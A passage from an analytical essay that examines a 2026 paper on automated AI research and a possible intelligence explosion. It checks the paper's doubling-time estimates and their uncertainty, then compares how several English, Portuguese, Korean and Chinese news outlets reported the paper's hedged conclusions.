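Chan and colleagues take average values from earlier research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, then

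time for nine doublings = 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the growth rate has risen more than tenfold, and a tenth of a year is about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r. The earlier research had central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, but a note at the end of the paper gives 90% credible intervals (ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability) of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which there is no explosion. With r at 0.73 and β unchanged, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months.

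The main text calls the uncertainty "substantial" and says the result holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottlenecks emerge. A supplement adds that past growth in computing power may have made the estimates of r too high, while other omissions may have made them too low. But only readers who look up the note learn that the uncertainty includes the opposite result. AI 2027 had the same problem, because it put its authors' later medians in a footnote.

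Chan and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to report how far they have automated their research, partly so that policymakers can estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. A serious possibility is enough to justify collecting that evidence, even without odds. Limits on how fast companies may improve their systems would be more burdensome, and a government would find it harder to defend them without some idea of how likely an explosion is.

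### How the press reported it

GovAI, where Chan works, kept the paper's level of caution in its summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The summary says preliminary evidence suggests that automation "could" radically accelerate progress.

Axios was less consistent. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the paper, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Further down, under the label "Reality check", he wrote that the researchers consider an explosion "far from certain" and listed obstacles such as limited computing power. The full article gives roughly the right impression, but a reader who stopped after the first few paragraphs would think the researchers had predicted an explosion as soon as AI can improve itself.

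The Next Web's report stayed closer to the original. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, wrote that automation "could" set off an explosion and kept the words "tentative extrapolations". She also wrote that AI "could" automate months-long projects by mid-2028, where Chan and colleagues wrote "will". A word-by-word comparison would count this change as an error, but few readers would come away with a different forecast, because "tentative" and "suggest" already weaken the original sentence.

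Dropping "tentative" matters more. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), from a Brazilian business magazine, attributes the 2028 date to "projections cited in the study" without calling them tentative, though it keeps the verb "may". *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), from the South Korean news site iNews24, goes further and reports that the researchers themselves think AI could automate most such projects within two years. Chan and colleagues had only reported what some extrapolations suggest.

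Exame reported the five-week figure without all of its conditions. It said that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half "if nothing blocks the process". That covers the bottlenecks, but the sentence doesn't mention that the year and a half begins only after AI has taken over all the research. A reader could easily count from September 2026 and expect the tenfold speed-up in early 2028, before the date by which, according to the extrapolations, AI would automate even months-long projects.

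*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, 董's article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says in its headline that a year of today's AI progress may in future take only five weeks. The headline keeps the "may", but the conditions appear only in the body, where 董 correctly mentions both full automation and continued returns to research. Axios used the reverse order, since here the hedge comes first and the "if" comes later.

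The largest change was in the Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper. The headline of 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, means "The age of AI developing AI … 'In an intelligence explosion, humanity perishes'". The quoted part is a bare conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the quotation marks suggest that the researchers said it. The article's first sentence is much weaker. It describes an explosion that "could" happen and, "in extreme cases", a loss of control that could end in extinction. Chan and colleagues had written that losing control "could potentially" lead to a range of catastrophes, with extinction at the far end.
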